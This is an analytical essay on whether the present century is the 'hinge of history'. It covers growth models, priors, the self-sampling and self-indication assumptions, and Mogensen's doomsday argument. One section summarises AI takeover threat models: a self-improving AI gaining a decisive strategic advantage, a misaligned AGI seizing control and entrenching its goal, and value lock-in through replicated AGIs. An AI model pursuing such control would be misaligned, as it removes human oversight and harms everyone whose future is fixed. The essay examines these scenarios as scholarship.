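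Another model fits the same history with sudden jumps. In a paper from 2000, Hanson treated the past as a series of separate growth periods, each with a steady rate far higher than the last, and suggested that output in the next one might double in a matter of days. On that view, two centuries of steady growth are little help in predicting when the next jump will come. Most economists expect neither growth toward infinity nor a jump. *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* cites long-range projections in which growth in income per person keeps slowing in most countries. Roodman accepts that this is a reasonable forecast from present conditions, since population growth is slowing and poorer countries will eventually finish catching up.

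For most of history, more output meant more people, who had more ideas. Growth may have stopped accelerating because, in the past century or so, people in most of the world have had fewer children as they have become richer. Growth could speed up again if machines did the work of human minds, because an economy can turn its output directly into more machines.

### Karnofsky's most important century

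Karnofsky builds a series of essays on this possibility. If people could copy human minds, or build AI that served the same purpose, the number of minds working on new technology could grow as fast as the economy could produce them. If output then doubled every year, it would reach the limits set by the atoms in the galaxy within about 250 years, or within about 20 if it doubled every month. Progress that would otherwise take thousands of years might fit into one lifetime, and this century would stand out sharply even from other centuries of fast growth.

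Unless MacAskill accepts that premise, he can still object that fast growth picks out a few thousand years rather than a particular century. Today's growth rate can last for at most about 82 more centuries, so Karnofsky can say from the growth figures alone that this will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. To say that it will be the fastest, he has to rely on advanced AI.

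He takes the same approach to the complaint that his view is too strange to believe. In an earlier essay in the series, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he considers whether humanity will build a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy. Someone who expects this to take many thousands of years still believes that we live at the very beginning of that civilisation's history, while someone who thinks it will never happen has to believe that something will stop humanity forever. Similarly, economic growth can speed up, fade away or end in a collapse, and any of these would make the last two centuries unusual.

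This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that life will continue indefinitely much as it has since 1950, but a weaker one to MacAskill, who already agrees that we live unusually early in history and during unusually fast growth. He can accept that every view is strange and still think it far stranger for the decisive moment to fall in this century than at some point in the next few thousand years.

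### How values could become permanent

Fast growth would settle the long-run future only if something kept people from changing direction long after the growth ended. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that an AI system might learn to improve its own intelligence, and that each improvement would make it better at finding the next. Within days or weeks, it might surpass all of humanity combined. The first such system might then gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to overcome all opposition. Its goals, or those of whoever controlled it, would determine what happened to every resource within reach.

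A more general version of this view does not require such a sudden takeover. The most pivotal moment might come when one generation learns to engineer the motives of the next, through AI, genetic engineering or much better brainwashing, because until then children can always reject their parents' beliefs. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill credits this idea to the researcher Carl Shulman.

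In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman explain how AI could preserve a set of values. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches human ability in every area. They define values as locked in once powerful actors, who could earlier have ended up with many different values, are likely to end up only with values from a much narrower range. Society can keep changing within that range.

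MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) illustrates their argument with a dominant world power that wants to keep its constitution forever. The power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it, makes military and police robots obey that AGI, and stores copies of it in many places so that no single attack can destroy it. As the working versions learn and change, the power reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

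To carry out the plan, engineers must be able to give an AGI a precise goal, copy the AGI exactly and detect any change in its goal. Copying is the easiest, since people already copy software without error. The plan also has political requirements. One state, company or alliance must come to dominate the world, or several must reach a balance of power that none can upset. Whoever is in charge must want permanence, and must hand the army and the police over to machines before anyone can prevent it. Rival countries could also lock in a treaty this way, but each would need to verify that the other's machines would uphold it.

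A failure at the technical stage could still settle the long-run future. If engineers gave an AGI the wrong goal and it took control, it could use the same copies and checks to protect that goal. Political failure is more reassuring, because a government that lost power before it could automate its army would leave its successors free to choose differently.

MacAskill describes other ways that power, values or beliefs could become permanent. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself and stayed in power indefinitely. People who design their successors could give them values that make rebellion unthinkable, so a dictator would not need spies. And people who could edit their own minds might make themselves permanently certain of a religion or loyal to a party.

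One objection is that history offers almost no examples of such permanence, since empires fall and beliefs change. MacAskill replies that this is largely because rulers die, cannot choose their successors' values and cannot build institutions that stay faithful to them. He argues that technology could remove all of these limits. Short periods of security might also grow into long ones, which *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) calls lock-in escape velocity. For example, a world government that was secure for ten years could use that time to develop ways to stay secure for a hundred.

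He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread, so he thinks events this century will settle roughly a third of what is still open. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than extinction or a takeover by AI. The estimate relies on his view that AGI has a reasonable chance of arriving within our lifetimes and setting off an explosion in technology, so it gives anyone who doubts that view no independent reason to think this century is decisive.

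### Is AI exceptional?

MacAskill himself used to doubt it. He expected steady trends to continue and distrusted any claim to live at a special time. In 2025, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, interviewed him about this earlier scepticism and headed that part of the transcript "wrong(ish)". He had been informally comparing his approach with that of people who reasoned from the details of particular technologies, and he thought they had better predicted the spread of Covid, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI.

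He also thought the evidence about AI had improved greatly since 2017. By 2025, models did fairly well on tests of machine learning research, the skill they would need to speed up their own development. Rapidly growing investment was taking AI from a tiny part of the economy to a large one, a change that can happen only once. He therefore expected unusually rapid progress over the next five to ten years, and took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five.

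His informal comparison is weak evidence, as he partly admits by wishing he had done it more formally. People remember successful predictions, and several of his examples come from a community he belongs to. He also acknowledges that superforecasters do not share his views, though their poor forecasts of AI progress give his change of mind some support. The argument from investment is also limited, because spending cannot keep growing faster than the economy forever. If AI has not matched humans by the time that growth slows, further progress may take much longer.

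Other writers think AI will follow the pattern of earlier inventions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI, like electricity, may change a great deal but only over decades. Firms and public bodies have to reorganise their work before they benefit from a new technology, and they adopt it cautiously where mistakes are dangerous. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad criticises the idea that AI could improve itself ever faster. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, and that one slow step can hold back the whole research process.

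MacAskill accepts some of this. AI might invent thousands of drugs, but patients would still have to take part in trials, and a proper study of how diet affects lifespan could take 70 years. He expects mathematics and computer science to move much faster. To show why uneven progress could be dangerous, he imagines the technology of the past century arriving in a tenth of the time while people think no faster. The Manhattan Project would last about three months, and the Cuban missile crisis would be over in little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, thought that leaders with only a day to decide would probably have taken much riskier action. Slow institutions are therefore a reason to expect ordinary life to change gradually, but they could also make a sudden change in military technology harder to survive.

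The disagreement about self-improvement is over whether AI can add research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder. Thorstad is right that ideas have become harder to find, but Roodman showed that growth can still explode under those conditions if investment in research rises fast enough. Neither result shows which effect will be larger once AI does most of the research. That depends on how much of the work AI can do without people, and on how far progress relies on experiments and new hardware that take time whether people or AI direct the work.

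Even on MacAskill's revised view, this century would not be decisive on its own. If it settles a third of what is still open, later centuries will settle the other two-thirds. A third is still far more than a proportional share for one century, and a great change from his earlier position. But even if this century is pivotal, people alive now may not have much influence over the outcome, and if events move fast enough to settle so much in a few years, people might also have less time to work out what to do.

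## How improbable is it that we live at the decisive time?

This century is only one of all the centuries, past and future, in which the decisive moment could fall. Before we consider any evidence about weapons or AI, this century therefore seems unlikely to be the one.

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer uses a simple version of this argument against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who believes that his lifetime overlaps with the most important period in human history. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years and Harari may live for 100, so his life covers about 0.03% of that time. (DeBoer gives 0.33%, which is ten times too high.) This version counts all years equally, even though far more people live in some centuries than in others, and it leaves out the future. MacAskill counts people instead and includes everyone still to come, which makes the probability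 far lower.

### From random sampling to one in a million trillion

MacAskill starts from Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, under which you should reason as if you were a random member of all observers of your kind. If m people out of n have some property, your prior probability of having it is m/n. About 5.4 million people live in Scotland, so a Scot who knows nothing about her sense of humour should put her chance of being among the 100 funniest people there at 1 in 54,000.

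For the hinge hypothesis, m is a million, because MacAskill is asking whether we are among the million most influential people ever. To estimate n, he works out how many people there could be. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, which is 10 million centuries. At only a billion people per century, that makes 10,000 trillion people. If they also settled one in a thousand of the galaxy's 100 billion stars, with as many people around each, the total would be a trillion trillion, or 10^24. The prior is then

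10^6 / 10^24 = 10^−18

or one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the prior is one in 100 million, which is more like winning a lottery.

The odds form of Bayes's rule shows how much evidence it would take to raise the second figure to 10%. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and the prior odds are about 1 to 100 million. The Bayes factor would therefore have to be 100 million divided by 9, or about 11 million, which MacAskill rounds to 10 million. With a prior of one in a million trillion, the Bayes factor would have to be about 10^17.

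He compares this with a clinical trial. Under reasonable assumptions, a randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, has a Bayes factor of about 3. By convention, a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". MacAskill sees no reason to give the arguments for a time of perils or for value lock-in much more weight than a good trial, let alone three million times as much. They are informal arguments about events that have not happened. They mostly do not extend a measured trend or rely on a well-understood mechanism, and few outside critics have examined them in depth.

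The comparison makes the task look a little harder than it is, because the Bayes factors of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Fifteen independent trials with a factor of 3 each would have a combined factor of about 14 million. But the arguments about AI, pathogens and economic growth are not independent. Many come from the same few writers, and a mistake in how those writers think about the future could affect all of their arguments.

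### Unlikely and fishy

People are often right to believe things that were extremely improbable in advance. If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal all 52 face up, the chance of getting that exact sequence was about 1 in 10^68. You can still be confident that the cards are in the order you see, because looking at them gives you strong enough evidence to overcome even that low prior probability.

Suppose instead that the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of clubs, then the two to the ace of diamonds, and so on. A proper shuffle is as likely to produce this sequence as any other, but this sequence has a rival explanation, which is that nobody shuffled the pack. Say that, before seeing the cards, you put the chance of an unshuffled pack at one in a million, and the chance that such a pack would be in this order at one in a thousand. The chance of both is one in a billion,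 about 10^59 times the chance of getting the sequence from a shuffled pack. MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" when it has a rival explanation of this kind.

He thinks the hinge hypothesis is fishy because people who seem to be living at the hinge of history may simply be reasoning badly:

P(reasoning poorly) × P(seems like the hinge | reasoning poorly) ≫ P(reasoning correctly) × P(seems like the hinge | reasoning correctly)

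MacAskill does not put numbers into the inequality, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that we reason poorly about this question, and that poor reasoners conclude 1% of the time that they live at the hinge. The left side is then one in a thousand. People who reason correctly will reach that conclusion almost only when it is true, so with a prior of one in 100 million, the right side is 0.9 in 100 million. With these numbers, if we conclude that we live at the hinge, bad reasoning is over 100,000 times more likely than correct reasoning to be the explanation.

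With a prior of 1 in 20, however, the right side is 4.5%, and correct reasoning is the better explanation by 45 to 1. The charge of fishiness therefore depends on a low prior. The charge does explain why we can't treat the hinge hypothesis like a random deal of cards, since we can't tell how influential a century is just by looking.

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill tried to estimate how often people are misled by strong-looking evidence that their own time is decisive. He supposed that people in at least one of the past hundred centuries would have had such evidence, had they thought about it. Candidates include the lifetimes of the Buddha and Muhammad, the Reformation and the world wars. If so, an ordinary century has at least a 1% chance of producing such evidence, and the Bayes factor is at most 100. His prior in that post was 1 in 100,000, for a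 century rather than a person, and a factor of 100 raises it to only about 1 in 1,000.

### Is it stranger to be influential or to be early?

In *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2020) agrees that our situation is strange, but he thinks the strange part is how early we live rather than how influential we are. If a vast number of people are still to come, it is already astonishing that we are among the first 100 billion or so. Perhaps a tenth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so being in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as being this early. Anyone who demands incredible evidence that this century is the most influential should therefore demand almost as much evidence that we are this early.

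We can see the force of this by splitting MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion into parts. The chance of being among the first 100 billion people out of a trillion trillion is 1 in 10 trillion. Suppose the million most influential people all belong to that early group and live in the same century, which contains a tenth of the group. An early person then has a 1 in 10 chance of living in that century, and someone who does has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one of the million. Multiplying the three chances gives one in a million trillion.

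Most of the improbability therefore comes from being early, and MacAskill's version of the hypothesis already implies that we are early, because it includes the claim that an astronomical number of people are still to come. The 1 in 10,000 is about who you are, not when you live, and a rich donor or a senior official has a good deal of evidence about who they are. Only the 1 in 10 is about whether the decisive century is this one or an earlier one.

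This argument works only if the most influential people live early. Shlegeris finds that plausible in advance, partly because the first small groups of humans could easily have died out, and partly because of the arguments for a time of perils. But MacAskill also counts the next few thousand years as early, and if a hundred centuries are equally good candidates, the probability falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100.

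Shlegeris thinks people who still find it too strange that we are so early should doubt that the future is long, or suspect that they live in a simulation, before they doubt that early people have great influence.

He also criticised what the 2019 post implied about extinction. MacAskill had assumed a 0.01% chance that civilisation would last a trillion years, or 10 billion centuries. If r is the risk of extinction in a typical century, then

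(1 − r)^10,000,000,000 = 0.0001

and r is about one in a billion. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the tightest bound from the survival record. Greg Lewis, another participant in the debate, pointed out that on the same assumption no more than one century in a million could have a risk above about 0.1%. An assumption about how long humanity might last would thus have settled how dangerous nuclear weapons are. MacAskill later restated the prior so that it applies only on the condition that civilisation lasts a given number of centuries, and Shlegeris accepts that this objection no longer holds.

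His complaint about earliness still applies, and he thinks it also counts against MacAskill's advice to invest. If money can grow exponentially for very long periods, people who live early can do far more good than almost anyone who comes after them. A strong presumption that we are not exceptional would also rule that out. MacAskill's definition of influence excludes investment, so he does not contradict himself, but he needs to explain why the presumption should apply to spending and not to saving.

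### Ord's declining prior

In the comments under the 2019 post, Ord agreed that if the prior were as low as MacAskill said, the evidence could not overcome it, but he was quite sure it was the wrong prior. He thinks that when a range extends indefinitely in one direction, as time does, the probability should shrink along it instead of staying level up to an arbitrary end point. A more specific reason to expect a decline here is that extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, so an early case rules out later ones.

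If the chance of such an event were known to be 10% in every century that humanity reaches without one, the chance that it first happened in the first century would be 10%, in the second 9% and in the third 8.1%. When nobody knows the rate, one can use Laplace's rule of succession. It starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally probable, and each century without the event then makes the high rates less credible. After n such centuries, the chance that the event happens in the next one is

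1 / (n + 2)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is 1 in 2,002. Ord prefers the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and near 1. It gives

1 / (2n + 2)

or 1 in 4,002. He rounds the two figures to 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000, because the small additions depend only on how one divides up the time.

Ord then measures history in people instead of centuries. He estimates that about one in twenty of the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century amounts to about a twentieth of human history rather than a two-thousandth. This raises the chance of a pivotal event in the next century to 5% under Laplace's rule and 2.5% under the Jeffreys prior. He thinks the available evidence could easily raise either figure above 10%.

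He adds that MacAskill's conclusion fails even for someone who is unsure which prior to use. Someone who gives 10% weight to Ord's prior of 5% and 90% weight to MacAskill's prior of one in 100 million has an overall prior of about 0.5%, which is half a million times MacAskill's.

One reply in the thread exposed a weakness in Ord's argument. By Laplace's rule, humanity had only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through its first 2,000 centuries without a pivotal event. A theory on which such events are extremely rare would have predicted the quiet correctly. If we had given the two equal weight at the start, Laplace's rule would now keep only about 1/2,000 of the weight, and the chance of a pivotal event this century would be about 1 in 4 million. If we count people in 20 equal groups instead of centuries, the chance would be about 1 in 500. Ord acknowledged that the effect he described may shrink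 or vanish if we mix the priors before taking the quiet past into account. His 5% therefore depends on trusting a rule that has predicted poorly so far, unless a pivotal event has already happened without our recognising it.

### MacAskill's objections

MacAskill replied that he and Ord were giving priors for different claims. Ord's is that extinction or lock-in happens this century, and MacAskill's is that he himself is one of the most influential people ever. The first concerns whether the time is pivotal and the second whether it is influential. MacAskill prefers to ask about influence because the answer bears on what to do.

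To show that Laplace's rule does not work for influence, he imagines that exactly three people will ever live. The first has a probability of 1/2 of being the most influential. If she is not, the second has 1/3, and if neither is, the third has 1/4. The total is

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

But one of the three has to be the most influential, so the probabilities should add up to 1. In the same way, the first human would have had to give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow.

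Ord answered that he would not use the rule for strength, beauty or other superlatives when the total population is known. He would use it when the population is radically uncertain, or when an early event prevents later ones. For an event like lock-in, the total of 3/4 makes sense because the remaining 1/4 is the chance that the event does not happen in any of the three lifetimes.

MacAskill also objected that the result depends on where one starts counting. Counting from the industrial revolution, two and a half centuries ago, gives this century a chance of more than 1 in 5, while counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* gives about 1 in 20,000. Ord replied that the starting point matters much less if we count people, because populations were tiny for so long. His reply works for earlier starting points but not for later ones, since a large share of all the people who have ever lived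 were born after 1750. MacAskill's own prior similarly depends on how long he assumes the future will be.

MacAskill also worried, though less confidently, that the rule can be applied to too many events. If the lock-in of some set of values has a 5% chance this century, then it seems the lock-in of fascist values, of Kantian values and of each kind of utilitarian values does too. With enough separate possibilities, some lock-in becomes almost certain. Ord suggested first estimating how long each kind of event would take to have an even chance of happening, and then using Laplace's rule only to revise that estimate as time passes without the event. This is a sensible repair, but the 5% then depends partly on a judgement about how soon we should have expected lock-in to begin with, so it no longer comes from a neutral rule.

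Ord also objected that MacAskill's prior proves too much. If we learned that humanity would end in the next century, it would hardly be surprising if that century, or this one, were the most influential. So if it is almost impossible that we live at the most influential time, extinction and lock-in must also be almost impossible in our time, before anyone has studied the weapons or machines that might cause them. MacAskill can now avoid this conclusion for extinction, because his restated prior applies only if the future is long, but it is harder to avoid for lock-in, which does not shorten the future. In his later paper he accepts the consequence, and says that anyone who finds the hinge hypothesis hard to believe has to reject Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's account of how AI will take control of the future.

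### Firsts and mosts

We can also choose between priors by checking which would have done better in the past. One commenter, probably Carl Shulman, argued that MacAskill's kind of prior would have failed badly. Someone who spread the probability evenly over a vast future would have thought it extremely unlikely that life would reach the Moon in humanity's first million years, or that the first 10,000 years of farming would lead to the modern world. Both happened, which is strong evidence for a less dogmatic prior.

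Another commenter, probably the researcher Ben Garfinkel, replied that Ord's kind of prior would have failed too, because it would have made it very unlikely that these events would take so long. He also distinguished "firsts" from "mosts". The first year in which someone is called Steve is likely to come early in the history of the name, but the year with the most Steves could come at almost any time. Since the Moon landing was a first and the most influential century is a most, the early arrival of many firsts does not show that the most influential century will also come early. He still found it plausible that periods with many firsts would tend to be influential.

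MacAskill made the related point that the early events help the case for the present only if they matter more than events still to come, which is what is in dispute. But extinction or permanent lock-in would leave later people with little or nothing to decide, so the century in which either first happens, or one shortly before, also has a good chance of being the most influential. People who expect such an event to determine the future have reason to use something like Ord's prior, while those who expect influence to rise and fall over millions of years, with no single event settling what follows, have reason to prefer MacAskill's.

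A third commenter tried to avoid choosing by averaging over many simple ways influence might change with time. Assuming a large future, he started with a 1% chance that the most influential moment falls in the next ten centuries, then raised it to 2% because earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse. That is about 0.2% per century, far above one in 100 million and far below 5%. He also put more than half the probability on the past.

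### The average of 1/N

Mogensen raises a different problem. His version of the hypothesis assumes only that the *expected* number of people is vast, which someone who fears extinction can accept. He shows that the low prior does not follow from this version.

Let N be the number of people alive now or in the future, counted in millions. If N is known to be n, the self-sampling assumption gives each of them a chance of 1/n of being among the million most influential. When N is uncertain, we have to weight each possible value by its probability:

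P(among the top million) = Σ (1/n) × P(N = n) = E(1/N)

If N is the size of the future, the average of 1/N, or E(1/N), can be very different from 1 divided by the average size, or 1/E(N). Suppose a coin toss decides whether a party has 2 guests or 998, and the host has one favourite guest. The expected number of guests is 500, and 1/500 is 0.2%. But a guest's chance of being the favourite is half of 1/2 plus half of 1/998, or just over 25%, and nearly all of that comes from the small party.

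In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. N is then 7,700, and this case alone contributes

0.1 × 1/7,700 = 1/77,000

to the prior. That is 13 orders of magnitude greater than one in a million trillion. If the other 90% goes to a future of a trillion trillion people, the expected number of people is still almost a trillion trillion. Mogensen credits William Kiely with having made similar points in the online discussion.

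Mogensen's calculation is correct, and it shows that a vast expected future does not by itself make the hinge hypothesis astronomically improbable. But almost all of the 1 in 77,000 comes from the case in which humanity fails to prevent its own extinction. If humanity survives to fill the galaxy, the prior is still one in a million trillion. Parfit and his followers think humanity has a fair chance of surviving, and that if it does, the people who brought it through will have been among the most influential ever. The calculation does not make that belief any more probable. To defend it, they need to argue, as Shlegeris and Ord do, that influence is concentrated among people who live early.

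MacAskill could also argue from the number of people who have already lived. There have been at least 100 billion, so the prior probability of being among the million most influential people is at most 1 in 100,000, however short the future is. Mogensen replies that whether we should spend or save depends on how our influence compares with that of people who come later. MacAskill also believes that people today are more influential than anyone before them.

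### How large an update?

Ben Snodin, in *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, regrets that MacAskill's paper does not give numbers for its conclusion. In 2019, MacAskill had put the probability that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, while calling the range "very made-up and very unstable". Lewis also pressed him on the numbers, noting that moving from a prior of one in 100 million to 0.1% takes a Bayes factor of about 100,000. MacAskill replied that living early, on one planet and in a time of rapid growth should together raise the probability a great deal.

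Lewis found this hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. These considerations are informal too, and MacAskill attaches caveats to each of them. If they can raise the probability by a factor of 100,000, it is unclear why arguments about AI or pathogens could not raise it by a further factor of about 100, to 10%. People who believe in a time of perils already know that they live early and on one planet, so Lewis thinks it is misleading to confront them with a prior that leaves those facts out.

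The two figures differ partly because one is about a century and the other is about a million people. MacAskill's prior for a century was 1 in 100,000, so he needed evidence to raise it by a factor of only 100 to 1,000. But even that is at least as strong as the evidence statisticians call decisive, and he got it from informal arguments, so Lewis's criticism stands. MacAskill did not think the criticism entirely fair, but he agreed that we could start from an overall judgement and treat the base rate as a reason to lower it.

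Lewis also suggested that we need to compare the present only with times to which we can pass on resources. MacAskill accepts that this is the comparison that matters for action, and considers a version of the claim restricted to the next thousand years. He still thinks it unlikely, before looking at the specific evidence, that now is the best time to act.

But the odds are no longer astronomical. Snodin supposes that there will be one 20-year period in the next 1,000 years when donors should spend rather than save, so the prior probability that we are in it is 1 in 50. He thinks this should make us sceptical that we are, but that we should probably still spend something now based on the prior alone.

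### Which claim is improbable?

The table shows how much evidence each of these starting points requires.

| Claim | Source and assumption | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| We are among the million most influential people ever | MacAskill, a trillion trillion people | 1 in 10^18 | 10^17 |
| The same | MacAskill, a hundred trillion people | 1 in 100 million | 11 million |
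| This is the most influential century | MacAskill in 2019 | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 |
| We are among the million most influential people from now on | Mogensen, 10% chance that we are the last generation | 1 in 77,000 | 8,600 |
| Extinction or lock-in happens this century | Ord, Laplace's rule over centuries | 1 in 2,000 | 220 |
| The same | Ord, Laplace's rule over people | 1 in 20 | 2 |
| We are in the best 20 years of the next 1,000 to spend | Snodin | 1 in 50 | 5 |

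The required evidence ranges from a factor of 2 to a factor of 10^17 depending on the claim, so we can't judge whether the arguments about AI or nuclear weapons are strong enough until we know which claim is meant. MacAskill makes a good case against asserting the first claim based on a few informal arguments, but hardly anyone needs to assert it. A donor deciding whether to act now does not have to be among the top million out of a trillion trillion people, and if she believes that so many are to come, she already knows that she is extremely early.

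For the claims that do bear on her decision, I think a prior between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20 is reasonable. Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 needs evidence with a Bayes factor of more than 100 to reach 10%. The base rate is therefore a good reason for her to be sceptical and to ask for much better evidence than she would for an ordinary claim, but not a reason to dismiss that evidence without examining it.

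The upper end of the range comes from Ord's 5% prior, which is for a pivotal event rather than an influential time. If people alive now could do something useful about only one such event in five, the prior for an influential time would be 1%, the top of the range MacAskill gave in 2019.

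## Does seeming to live at a decisive time point to something else?

Suppose the evidence that we live at a decisive time looks convincing, and that a vast number of people seem likely to live after us. A participant in the discussion of *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* saw only three ways to explain why we would seem so early and so influential. We may be extremely lucky. We may not be early at all, because the future is short or because we live in a computer simulation. Or early people may have less influence than they think. The dispute about priors concerned the first explanation, and how much luck we should be willing to believe in. Philosophers have also developed arguments for the other two.

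### The doomsday argument

Bostrom's *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* starts with two urns, one holding ten balls and the other a million, numbered from 1 upwards. You pick an urn without knowing which it is, draw a ball at random and get number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is 1 in 10 from the small urn and 1 in a million from the large one, so the Bayes factor is 100,000 and you can be almost certain that you picked the small urn.

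The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie apply this reasoning to the human species. Your birth rank is the number of people born before you, plus one. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, takes it to be 60 billion. Others in the debate put it nearer 100 billion, but any rank that someone holds on both hypotheses gives the same result. He compares a short history, in which 100 billion people ever live, with a long one, in which 100 trillion do. Say you have studied the weapons, the pathogens and the rest, and think the short history only 5% likely. The odds are then 19 to 1 in favour of the long one. If you reason as if you were a random member of all humans, the self-sampling assumption, you were 1,000 times less likely to have your particular rank in the long history. The odds become

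19 × 1/1,000 = 0.019

and the probability that humanity will end soon rises from 5% to about 98%, although you have learned nothing new about any weapon or disease.

Hardly anyone accepts the doomsday argument, but critics disagree about what is wrong with it. Bostrom wrote in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that he had met over a hundred objections, many of which contradicted one another. His own objection is about the reference class, the set of observers from which you treat yourself as a random draw. If our descendants changed so much that they no longer belonged to our class, humanity could have an enormous future even if few more observers like us ever lived. Mogensen replies that every inference from frequencies needs a reference class. An insurer, for example, must choose whether to compare a driver with others of her age, her town or her profession. That is true,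 but the insurer can check that choice against later claims, and nobody can do the same for the future of humanity.

### How the self-indication assumption cancels it

The most popular reply among people who accept random sampling is to add a second rule. The self-indication assumption is that your own existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which there are more observers, in proportion to their number. The idea behind it is that a world with more people had more chances to include you. The long history has 1,000 times as many people, so this rule multiplies its odds by 1,000, and your birth rank then divides them by 1,000:

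19 × 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 19

You end up where you began, with a 5% chance of a short history.

The rule has a consequence that is hard to accept, which Bostrom illustrates with a story about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed their theories of the universe to two. One implies a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. A cheap experiment would decide between them, but the philosopher tells the physicists not to run it, because the self-indication assumption already makes the larger universe a trillion times more probable. She does not know her birth rank in the universe, so she cannot use it to cancel that increase in probability.

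Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, tries to rescue the self-indication assumption by showing that the presumptuous philosopher does not need to know her birth rank. In Mogensen's simplified version, she knows that she is here, now, at a spot that exactly one person occupies on either theory. A random observer would be a trillion times less likely to be at that spot in the larger universe. This cancels the boost that the assumption gives the larger universe, so the physicists still have reason to run their experiment. Bostrom objects in his *Anthropic Preprint Archive* that everyone is somewhere, so everyone would have this reason to favour the smaller universe, whatever their particular evidence. This is less troubling for someone who accepts the self-indication assumption, since its boost to the larger universe also applies to everyone. Those who reject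 the assumption need another answer to the doomsday argument, and Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, maintain that one can consistently reject both the assumption and the argument.

### Why Mogensen thinks doomsday rings twice

Carter and Leslie's argument uses only our birth rank, or how early we live. Mogensen replaces birth rank with importance, and the resulting argument bears directly on the hinge hypothesis. He measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference, for better or worse, that any act open to her would make to the total value of history. Like MacAskill's notion of influence, this measure depends on what she could do, whether or not she does it.

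Suppose that 10 billion people live during the time of perils and that all of them are more important than anyone before or after. If history ends at 100 billion people, they make up the top 10%. If it runs to 100 trillion, they make up the top 0.01%. A random person is therefore 1,000 times more likely to be one of them in the short history. Learning that you are one of them raises the probability of a short history from 5% to 98%, as before.

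Mogensen argues that the self-indication assumption does not cancel this argument, even though it resembles the old one. The assumption raises the probability of a long history only once, and knowing your place and time already cancels that increase. Your birth rank then adds nothing. It counts against a long history only by showing that you were born before anyone who exists only in that history, and you already know this if someone occupies your place and time on both hypotheses. But your place and time do not tell you how important you are, so your importance is new evidence against a long history, with no further increase to offset it.

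| What you take into account | Effect on the odds of a long history | Odds, long to short |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the dangers | | 19 to 1 |
| Self-indication assumption | × 1,000 | 19,000 to 1 |
| Your place and time | ÷ 1,000 | 19 to 1 |
| Your birth rank | none | 19 to 1 |
| Your importance | ÷ 1,000 | 0.019 to 1 |

MacAskill, who accepts the self-indication assumption, agrees that it disposes of the doomsday argument and leaves the question about influence standing.

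The last row of the table is open to doubt, however, because it assumes that we had no prior reason to expect important people to live at one time rather than another. Suppose we had known in advance that the 10 billion most important people would be among the first 100 billion. Anyone who knows she is among those 100 billion then has a 1 in 10 chance of being important, whether history is short or long, so she learns nothing about its length by finding out that she is important. Our importance is surprising in a long history only to the extent that the important people could just as easily have come later.

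Shlegeris and Ord both gave reasons to expect influence to come early, and even a little confidence in those reasons changes the result. If we give a 10% chance to the view that the important people were bound to come early, and 90% to the view that they could have come anywhere, the last step divides the odds of a long history by about 10 instead of 1,000. The probability of a short history is then 34%. If we think the two views equally likely, it is below 10%, close to the initial 5%. Mogensen's argument, like MacAskill's low prior, therefore depends on whether we should expect influence to come early.

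### Doomed or powerless?

Mogensen looks for a belief we could revise so that our position would no longer seem so unusual in a long history, without concluding that humanity is doomed.

If the danger never passes, our level of risk is ordinary. That would be hardly more reassuring, since a constant risk of 15% a century would almost certainly end humanity within 3,000 years.

Alternatively, the risk might soon fall to almost nothing and rise again only near the end of the universe. The stars will stop shining after about 10^14 years, and much later proton decay will make carbon-based life impossible. If enough people are alive when these dangers arrive, our level of risk could be about average. Our importance would still be far above average, because people living then will have far fewer future lives to save, and perhaps no way to save them.

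The remaining possibility is that we have almost no power over the outcome. The time of perils may be real, but efforts to change the odds may have little effect because they have to work through slow institutions and complicated networks. Mogensen compares us to a herd of triceratops watching the asteroid come down. If this is right, we are not especially important, and we have no evidence of an early end. He says he does not know whether to accept this or the high chance of extinction, but he leans towards powerlessness. He also leaves open whether reducing the risk of extinction would then still be one of our priorities.

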